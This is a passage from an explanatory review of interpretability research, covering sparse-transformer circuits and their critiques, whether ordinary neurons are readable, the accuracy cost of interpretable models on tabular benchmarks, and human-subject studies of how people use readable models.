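The most worrying result came from sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also get the pronoun right by choosing the one that doesn't match the second name. Drori pruned the model on such sentences 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender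 sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

One cause is that the model rescales its hidden state to a standard size before the output layer. Pruning makes the hidden state smaller, so the rescaling magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale led to the right rule more often in the larger of two models, but made the results worse in the smaller one.

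Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI's experiments set them to their average. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had warned that averages are an imperfect test and that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter one, in which irrelevant nodes take values from other random inputs. In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting up networks' weights similarly argued that a program that can choose thousands of nodes to remove can pick a set whose errors happen to cancel. Removing random subsets, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, makes this harder.

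Drori's results are a good reason to distrust circuit size as a measure of interpretability, and therefore to distrust the 16-fold figure. They count less against the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in the full model. Drori blames the pruning and says the results don't show whether sparse training is a good idea.

Comparing circuits between models also involves choices that can affect the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits of a dense and a sparse model seemed to share many attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. This low overlap is a problem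 for the plan to learn about dense models by studying sparse ones.

### One weight at a time

A circuit describes a model's behaviour on one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text the model was trained on. The test needs no pruned circuit, so it avoids most of Drori's objections.

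The researchers set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. From these places, a language model writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies reverses at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply reverses at most 25%. The rule also may not apply to more than half of the text. For example, suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.00095, those places account for just 5%.

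The researchers then tested each rule on new text. In the strictest version, a rule had to hold up reliably over ten separate samples:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

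The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights sampled. (The range in the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% for sparse models, doesn't match the strict results.) The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one did about six times as well as the other. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but didn't change the models' ranking.

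Part of the difference may arise because a dense model spreads its computation across far more weights, so each has a smaller effect that is harder to measure and describe. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule, while the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects. The difference still helps someone reading a sparse model, but even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description.

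The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Few of them involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail the test. They can still add detail. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine incoming weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

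### Fewer active neurons

Other designs leave the connections alone and try to give each neuron a clearer job. In 2022 Anthropic researchers replaced the usual function inside each neuron with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

Each neuron's value shrinks more when other neurons in its layer have higher values. Values of 4, 1 and 0 become about 3.7, 0.05 and 0, so a single strong neuron stays almost unchanged. If four neurons all have a value of 1, each drops to 0.25, so a concept spread over many neurons is weakened. More neurons then seemed to respond to a single concept, but the models predicted worse until the researchers added a step that rescales the results. That step may preserve unrelated concepts in the small values, so a neuron can seem to respond to one concept when it also represents others.

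In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a hard limit instead. Each layer of their model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest stay active for each token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit, not the extra neurons. The sparse model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories.

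A third approach is a mixture of experts, which divides a layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. Large companies use this design to save computation. MONET and MoE-X adapt it for readability. MONET uses a very large number of tiny experts that can each specialise, while MoE-X favours experts in which few neurons are active. Splitting a layer into experts isn't enough by itself to make it readable. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the active units in ordinary mixtures still respond to several unrelated concepts.

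### Were ordinary neurons readable all along?

All these designs assume that the neurons of ordinary models are too muddled to read. Several studies from 2026 challenge that assumption.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored a circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right verb it keeps:

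faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything removed) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything removed).

The preference is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything removed and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing only those neurons destroyed almost all of the preference. A circuit made from the units of a sparse autoencoder needed about as many units.

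Earlier studies had found that neurons performed much worse than autoencoder units, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices of method. Those studies had measured the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with a different importance score, which treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed for each input and takes less compute, eliminated the remaining difference. Arora and colleagues fix removed neurons at their averages, as OpenAI did, so some of Drori's concerns apply here too. But they chose neurons by their importance scores rather than searching directly for the smallest set that works, which makes a misleading circuit less likely.

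Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He now thinks that many apparently unrelated functions developed from one another. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

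The 90% comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and he says it depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. Fewer neurons will count as muddled if the definition is loose enough to join "iy" with "do it yourself". The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more useful because it tests predictions. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They add that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

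Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama is active for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained tools. Neurons were also better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

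These findings come from different groups and mostly agree, so the view that ordinary neurons are unreadable now looks too pessimistic. Readers who only want to know what single neurons respond to have little reason to use 100 times more compute for a sparse model. The descriptions are still post hoc, because researchers must work them out and test them after training, but so are the descriptions of nodes in OpenAI's circuits.

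How hard it is to trace a whole calculation depends on how many neurons take part and how they connect. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's experts and the loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many for each token. Each of those neurons has thousands of connections, whereas the four central parts of OpenAI's quotation circuit have 41 between them.

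## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Making a model readable seems to require a large sacrifice in some cases and none in others. Weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, while the three-rule list from CORELS predicted new criminal charges about as well as COMPAS did. Researchers have disagreed for 25 years about which case is typical.

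In 2001 Leo Breiman argued that accuracy generally requires complexity. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict mostly disappears when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different results. For example, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that aren't in the data. She says that for most tabular problems of this kind, very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees, and computers at the time couldn't search for better ones.

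One of Breiman's critics had already reported a counterexample. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception.

Rudin limits her claim, accepting that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, where the right answer is nearly fixed. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Supporters of Breiman's view can add that restricting a model reduces accuracy more as the amount of data grows, because a flexible model can keep learning details that a short rule list cannot represent.

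### When a restriction helps

A flexible enough class of models includes every short rule list, so the best rule list can't be more accurate than the best model in that class. But nobody has the best model of either kind. A program has to learn from a limited number of cases, and its expected error has three parts:

expected error = noise that no model can predict + cost of the restriction + cost of learning from limited data.

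Restricting the model increases the second part and usually reduces the third.

Suppose a bank has 20 branches. At ten of them 25% of borrowers default, and at the other ten 35% do, but the bank doesn't know this. A flexible model estimates a separate rate for each branch from that branch's past loans. A restricted model uses one rate for the whole bank. Their estimates typically differ from the true rates by this many percentage points:

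| Past loans per branch | Separate rates | One rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| 79 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With 20 loans per branch, chance distorts the separate rates so much that the single rate is nearly twice as accurate, even though no branch has a true rate of 30%. With 500 loans per branch, the separate rates are clearly more accurate. More data can't improve the single rate, which will always be at least 5 points off.

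The noisier the outcomes, the more data the flexible model needs to become more accurate than the simple one. If everybody defaulted at ten branches and nobody at the others, one past loan per branch would be enough to learn the true rates, while a single rate for the whole bank would be 50 percentage points off no matter how many loans the bank had made. Recognising chairs is closer to this low-noise case.

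Simple models are still unlikely to win often, because a program can also restrain a flexible model. With 79 loans per branch, moving each branch's rate halfway towards the overall average reduces the typical error to 3.7 points, which is lower than the error in either column of the table. Good black-box methods do something similar when they stop training early or limit the size of their trees. In noisy problems, simple and flexible models will therefore probably be about equally accurate.

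### From noise to simple models

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) tries to prove when an accurate simple model must exist. It assumes that the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is large and that simple models can closely imitate complex ones. The models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together. If every point is within a kilometre of a simple model, and the Rashomon set contains a circle with a radius of one kilometre, there must be a simple model inside that circle.

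The next question is why Rashomon sets are so often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain it in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If someone then flips a random 20% of the labels, the model is wrong about 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192.
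2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a less reliable guide to performance on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks for overfitting notices the problem and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one in the class. This share is the Rashomon ratio. With so many good models left, some may be simpler still.

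For the second step, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) × ln(M/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) × ln(M/δ) ),

where *n* is the number of training cases, *M* is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 5%, the limit is 6.6 percentage points when the variance is 0.09 and 9.2 points when it is 0.192.

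The third step is a prediction about analysts, which Semenova and colleagues support with experiments. When they flipped more labels in four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. The fourth step is a theorem about decision trees with yes-or-no features. Its two main assumptions are that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some of the features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. In tests with trees and linear models on 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio also fell as the models became more complex.

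Rudin and colleagues point out that the argument applies even if a complicated process produced the data, because the noise still prevents a program from learning the complicated pattern reliably.

### What the theorems leave open

The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best one in their own class, so a class of uniformly poor models can have a high ratio. The analyst's check in the third step shows whether the simpler class is accurate enough. "Simpler" is also relative. Limiting trees to a depth of eight questions instead of ten is a simplification, but a tree can still have 256 leaves.

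In an interview with Scallan, Rudin said that simple models match complex ones "under very general conditions" when there is noise. Semenova and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by tight theoretical bounds. Their classification results also apply to models scored only on whether each answer is right or wrong. With some other losses, a single extreme case could determine which models count as good.

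Someone still has to search for a good simple model after proving that one exists, and the search can be slow even with a program such as GOSDT.

For photographs and text, the argument fails mainly because no short formula about pixels or letters closely matches a good network, so the assumption about imitation doesn't hold. Noise alone would not make the argument work. Predicting from a mammogram who will develop cancer within five years is a noisy problem, but a list of rules about single pixels would still be useless.

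### How large is the gap on tables?

Kruschel and co-authors compared seven kinds of additive model with five black-box models, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, on ten classification and ten regression datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the additive models were competitive in accuracy. However, twenty datasets is a small sample, and results on larger benchmarks are more mixed.

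In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) considered poor data the main problem with earlier benchmarks. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept only 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They tested 16 kinds of model, most of them with about 200 different settings each, on 9 or 30 splits of every dataset. They rated the models with the Elo system used in chess, comparing two models at a time by which predicts better on each dataset. An ordinary random forest is rated 1,000, and a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%.

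At their best settings, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) scored 1,292, ahead of a tuned random forest (1,201) and linear models (919). They scored below two popular boosted-tree programs, CatBoost (1,489) and LightGBM (1,532), and the best neural network (1,569). TabPFNv2, a network trained in advance on many other tables, scored 1,414, but this understates its strength. It could handle only 33 of the datasets, where it came first by a wide margin, and the ranking uses an ordinary random forest's results for the other 18.

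The difference of 240 points between LightGBM and the EBM means that LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets. But Elo ratings don't show how much it wins by, which varies a great deal:

| Prediction | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
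| Onset of diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Health risk in pregnancy | Log loss | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.461 | 0.405 |
| Noise from a wing section | Typical error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |

(Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for the other two measures.)

In the top three rows, the EBM is at most 0.004 behind the best model, which is within the uncertainty that Erickson and colleagues report. For the wing section, the best model's error is just over half the EBM's. Both results fit Rudin's account, since data on lending and disease are noisy and physical measurements are much less so.

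The other two rows fit it badly. In the coupon data, which come from a paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, drivers' choices are hard to predict even for the best model, yet the EBM loses 0.045. This may be because the EBM can't combine more than two features in one term. The pregnancy data sort cases into three risk levels, and the log losses mean that the EBM typically gives the right level a probability of about 57%, compared with 67% for the best model. A difference of that size could matter in a clinic. So noise makes a small gap likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset.

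*TabArena* doesn't include rule lists, point scores or optimal trees. An EBM has many curves and heat maps, so its results show little about how much accuracy a model that fits on an index card would lose. These ratings are also from mid-2025, and newer pretrained networks may have widened the gap.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own additive model, built from smooth curves, on a larger benchmark of 300 datasets. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. But this model has a term for every pair of features instead of a selected few. With 24 features, a reader would have 276 heat maps to look at, so part of the model's accuracy comes from terms that make it harder to read.

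### When the new cases are different

Most benchmarks, including *TabArena*, use randomly chosen test cases, so these resemble the training cases. A bank that opens in a new area can't assume that its customers there will resemble those in its training data. To imitate this situation, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region from the middle of each dataset, such as all houses within a certain range of sizes and ages, and tested the models on it. They used a search program to find regions that were hard to predict from the remaining data.

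They compared their additive model with LightGBM on 22 datasets, using R², the share of the variation that a model explains. Both models did worse on the missing regions, but the additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247, though more than half of that came from two datasets, and its median advantage was about 0.12. The comparison covers only one additive model and one black box, and it leaves out datasets on which both failed. Still, it suggests that tests on random splits can exaggerate what a black box gains in use, at least when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same and only the mix of cases changes.

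### Images and text

No benchmark like *TabArena* covers the readable networks, so the best available figures are those from each design's own tests:

| Design | Task | Cost compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Bird species | 2.4 percentage points more errors |
| ProtoPNet | Bird species | From 3.5 points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate |
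| Steerling-8B's concept layer | General text | Somewhat higher loss in small trial models |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Python code | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |

The image designs lose fairly little accuracy because they leave most of the network unchanged, whereas weight-sparse transformers restrict every layer. This suggests that the loss grows with how much of the computation a person is supposed to follow. The table therefore doesn't show that making a model readable reduces accuracy more for language than for images.

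### Measuring the gap

A particular bank or hospital can't decide what to do from averages over many datasets, but it can fairly easily measure the gap on its own data. A quick way to start is to run several standard methods. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, Semenova, Rudin and Parr take this as a sign that the Rashomon set may be large and that a slower search for a readable model is worthwhile.

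*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then trying additive models and then more complex ones, measuring performance at each step. It cites a finding by Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the task.

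Both models need equally careful tuning, on data separate from the final test. Erickson and colleagues found that choosing settings with a single held-out set, instead of cross-validation, made every kind of model look much worse than it was and changed the ranking. A badly tuned black box can hide the accuracy lost by using a readable model, while an untuned CART tree can exaggerate that loss.

The final test should compare the models on the same cases, because only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose a bank tests a network and a rule list on 2,000 past loans and they disagree on 160. The network is right on 85 of these and the list on 75. The network is ahead by 10 cases, or half a percentage point, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √160, or 13 cases. The bank would need almost 13,000 test cases to establish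 a lead of half a point with reasonable confidence. Many reported differences between models are smaller than half a point and come from tests with fewer cases.

If the gap is real, the bank should work out how many decisions it affects. With 10,000 applicants a year, half a point is 50 extra mistakes. The bank can compare these with the mistakes that people catch because they can read the model. Suppose loan officers who see which rule refused an applicant find a wrong debt figure in 1% of files, and correcting it changes the decision half of the time. That also comes to 50 decisions, so the two models lead to the same number of mistakes.

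Officers will sometimes overrule a correct decision, and the bank should subtract those cases from this count. It should also leave out errors it could have caught with a black box, for instance by sending applicants a copy of their data. The most valuable corrections may improve every later prediction, as in Rudin's work on New York's power grid.

A model can score well on past cases by learning a pattern that would be harmful in use, as the pneumonia model did with its asthma term. The bank or hospital should therefore also test both models on cases from a later year or a different site, and ask people who know the field to look for such patterns.

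Whether a black box's extra accuracy justifies using it depends on the stakes. An advertiser loses little by using a black box that is half a point better, and nobody needs to contest an advert. For a parole decision, the same half point is not worth having, because the defendant loses the chance to show that the model used a wrong fact or a bad rule. On the pregnancy data the gap is much larger, and refusing the better model could harm patients. A clinic could first look for what the readable model is missing, such as a combination of three measurements, and add it as a named feature. If the gap remains, the clinic has a good case for using the black box, provided it tests that model thoroughly on its own patients.

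## Do people understand and use these models better?

The bank argued for a readable model on the assumption that loan officers would use it to catch wrong debt figures. Experiments on how people use models test different things, such as whether people can predict a model's decisions, notice when it is wrong, follow it when it is right, or make better decisions with it than without it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An officer who knows all three rules by heart can predict every refusal and still refuse the wrong people because she never checks the figures that go into the rules.

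### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its output. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' predictions were nearly always identical, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

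In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly better than other participants at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on typical apartments, where people with a model were more accurate than people without one but, on average, less accurate than the model alone.

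Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they overpriced an apartment the researchers had invented with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that people who could see the weights corrected this large error less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made worse estimates, and people without any model did best.

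Three later experiments changed the design, and the table lists the main change in each:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Correcting the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Worse with visible weights, but no significant difference after a warning |

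The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also hardly changed when the researchers labelled the black box "Human Expert".

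### Why would people notice less when they see more?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload: people who are busy with the weights overlook what is odd about the apartment. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction, and their guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those who saw the two weights guessed the model's prediction well, and because that prediction was too high, so was the number on their screen. But the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

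Some results fit the overload explanation well. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, following it and pricing typical apartments. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are unlikely to overload anyone. The warning would also have helped people who missed the extra bathrooms for other reasons. It seems safer to say that the weights drew attention away from the apartment.

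This suggests some cheap remedies for the bank. Its software could flag unusual applicants, ask officers for their own judgement first, and hide the rules until someone asks for them. The experiments tested the first remedy directly and give some support to the second.

### Are readable models easier to predict?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested people closer to the decisions, 168 from schools and 168 from real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one readable model (a decision tree or a linear model) and one random forest, with or without SHAP scores.

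On average, people predicted the readable models' outputs no better than the random forest's. They were also no better at naming the most important feature, and they rated the readable models more confusing. With trees, many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or the end of a branch as the most important, although the instructions had said which features mattered most.

Differences in practice and task may explain why these results seem to contradict the apartment experiments, where the small transparent model was easiest to predict. Participants in those experiments first practised on ten apartments and needed to learn only two weights. Here, each person made a single yes-or-no guess per model, and common sense may be enough for that. For example, people can guess that a student who has failed before will probably fail again, whichever model they are shown. Bell and colleagues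 also found that the question about the most important feature confused some people. The study shows that people don't automatically understand a tree diagram or a formula, but it is weak evidence that trained users would find a small tree as hard to predict as a random forest.

### Believing wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies on images, with 50 people each. The studies compared GradCAM, a post hoc heat map, with ProtoPNet and two other designs with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a prototype is present. Participants saw photographs of birds without the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

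| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct answer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

(The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly. Guessing gives 25%.)

Built-in explanations had no consistent advantage. People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet may have helped a little, since people believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5 points for GradCAM. But people did best with GradCAM when they had to choose among four explained answers.

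Kim and colleagues also asked people how similar the matched patches looked. The participants' ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument that these networks and people judge similarity differently.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, though many of these models don't reach decisions that way. The objection is fair because someone using the real ProtoPNet could see that a poor match had a low score. But HIVE's researchers had simplified the displays because the originals, such as the full ProtoTree with its 511 decision points, were too much for people in pilot tests.

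### Do doctors do better?

Clinicians say they want to understand AI systems. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care staff agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. But this is an opinion about trust, and more trust does harm when the system is wrong.

Measured gains come mostly from seeing the AI's answer rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues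 found much the same in a task involving sparrows, where most of the improvement came from the model's answer rather than its concepts.

Other studies are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, clinicians were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had explanations. But that study and two others of the 11 also found signs of over-reliance or related biases, which were most likely when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

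Few of these studies tested models that are interpretable by design. One that did, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), presents a prototype-based network for classifying six patterns in recordings of brain activity. Users classified the patterns better with its help. This could be valuable in intensive care, where recognising such patterns is the hard part of using the 2HELPS2B score. But the reported gain is for the assistance as a whole, so the prototypes may have helped users little beyond the network's answer. The paper's acknowledgements also mention only eight participants.

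In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a better design for this question. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images in three stages, with help from a prototype model. The researchers separately measured trust, reliance, performance and whether the reliance was appropriate. Ten people are too few to settle how clinicians in general respond. So far, the studies of professionals make it more plausible that explanations help, but they don't establish that a readable model leads to better medical decisions than an equally accurate black box.

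### Experts who inspect the whole model

Supporters of readable models can reply that most of these studies test people, often lay people, on single predictions, whereas the main benefit may come from experts who inspect a whole model before anybody uses it. The standard example is the pneumonia model, whose curves let researchers find the asthma problem in advance.

The apartment experiments provide evidence for this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design an apartment for which their model would make a bad prediction because they saw the large weight on bathrooms, and they note that a black box would have required much more testing. Seeing the weight helped the researchers find the fault in advance, but it made participants less likely to correct it in a single case. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) also cites a 2015 study by Kulesza and co-authors as evidence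 that people debug a model better when their expectations match its behaviour.

The most direct test of inspecting models gave less encouraging results. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used an EBM with its curves, and five used SHAP scores for a model of boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age.

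Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the test. Only four noticed the false ages, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. Yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One EBM user saw the spike at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident in the model but about as willing to deploy it as the others. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use, and fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant.

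People still read the EBM's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and those using the EBM were more sceptical when the names were wrong. Some of its developers worked on the comparison, though they also reported how badly people used the EBM. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

These participants knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the data, and they spent about an hour or less on a model that would never affect anyone. Doctors who examine a model for their own hospital have more knowledge and better reasons to look carefully. The study also had no group that worked without charts, so it can't show how many faults people would have found by testing a black box. It does show that trained people can inspect a model and miss a visible fault. A hospital should therefore give its inspectors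 specific questions, such as "Why does the curve jump here?", and require answers before it uses the model.

### How to measure understanding

People's ratings are a poor guide to how much a transparent model or an explanation helps them. In the first apartment experiment, people had slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box but followed both equally. In HIVE, people said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones, even though the explanations had seldom helped them spot errors.

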